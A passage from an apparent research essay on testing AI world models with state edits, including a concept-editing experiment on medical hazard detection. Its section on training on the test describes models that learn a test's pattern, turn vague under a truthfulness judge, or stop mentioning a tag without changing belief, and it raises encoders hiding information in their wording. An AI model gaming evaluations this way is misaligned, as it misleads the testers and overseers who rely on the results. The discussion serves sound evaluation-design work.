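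One precaution is to keep each edit within the range of what the model normally writes. Basu and colleagues did this when editing numbers instead of text. They used Steerling-8B, a language model with a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts, to detect hazards in written patient cases. For each case, they changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with its type of hazard and, for comparison, randomly chosen concepts.

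| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Hazard concepts set to naturally high values | 19 of 85 (22%) | 24 of 47 (51%) |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |

The natural values did about as much damage as the zeros, so unusual values alone probably did not cause the damage. Changing hazard concepts did not have a statistically significantly different effect from changing random ones, so the concepts' names were little help in predicting what changing them would do. But each high value was natural only on its own, and twenty of them together may never occur in a real case. Similarly, a text state can consist entirely of ordinary sentences that together describe a very unusual kitchen.

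A tester can avoid editing by searching the encoder's own output for pairs of states that differ in one statement, such as the milk's location, and comparing the predictions. Both states are natural because the encoder produced them. But such pairs will be scarce when states are long, and they will cover common statements much better than rare ones. If the encoder carries extra information in its wording, the two states may also differ in ways the tester doesn't notice.

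The tester could also train a classifier to tell edited states from natural ones. If it succeeds, the edits are recognisable, and the tester can look for the reason. If it fails, the world model might still detect a difference that the classifier missed.

### Training on the test

Developers might reasonably reward a world model for passing the edit test, as Gao and colleagues' deletion reward already does in a simple form. This risks teaching the model the pattern of the test. If every edit in training moves an object to the table, the model could learn to use statements about tables and still not use the rest.

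Bazzani and Mossing had a similar problem when they tried to make their autoencoders' descriptions more accurate. They used a language model as a judge to reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, presumably because a vague claim is less likely to be false. When they used the reward only in the last 50 rounds, the claims became more accurate without a clear loss on most other measures.

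The study of tagged false facts has two related limitations, which its authors acknowledge. Its training penalises any mention of the tag, so a model could learn to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more strongly. Most of the false facts held back for testing came from the same generator as those used in training, so success on them is weak evidence of success on other kinds of facts.

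If developers train on edits, testers should hold back whole types of edit, not just individual examples. If a model was trained on changes of location, they could test it on temperatures, negations or swaps, in a game it has not seen, using edits written by people who had no part in the training. This works only while the held-back edits stay out of training, so testers need new ones once developers have used the results to improve the model. Testers also have to judge whether new edits differ enough from the training edits. A model that had learned only to follow changes of location would still pass a new edit that moved the milk to a shelf instead of the table.
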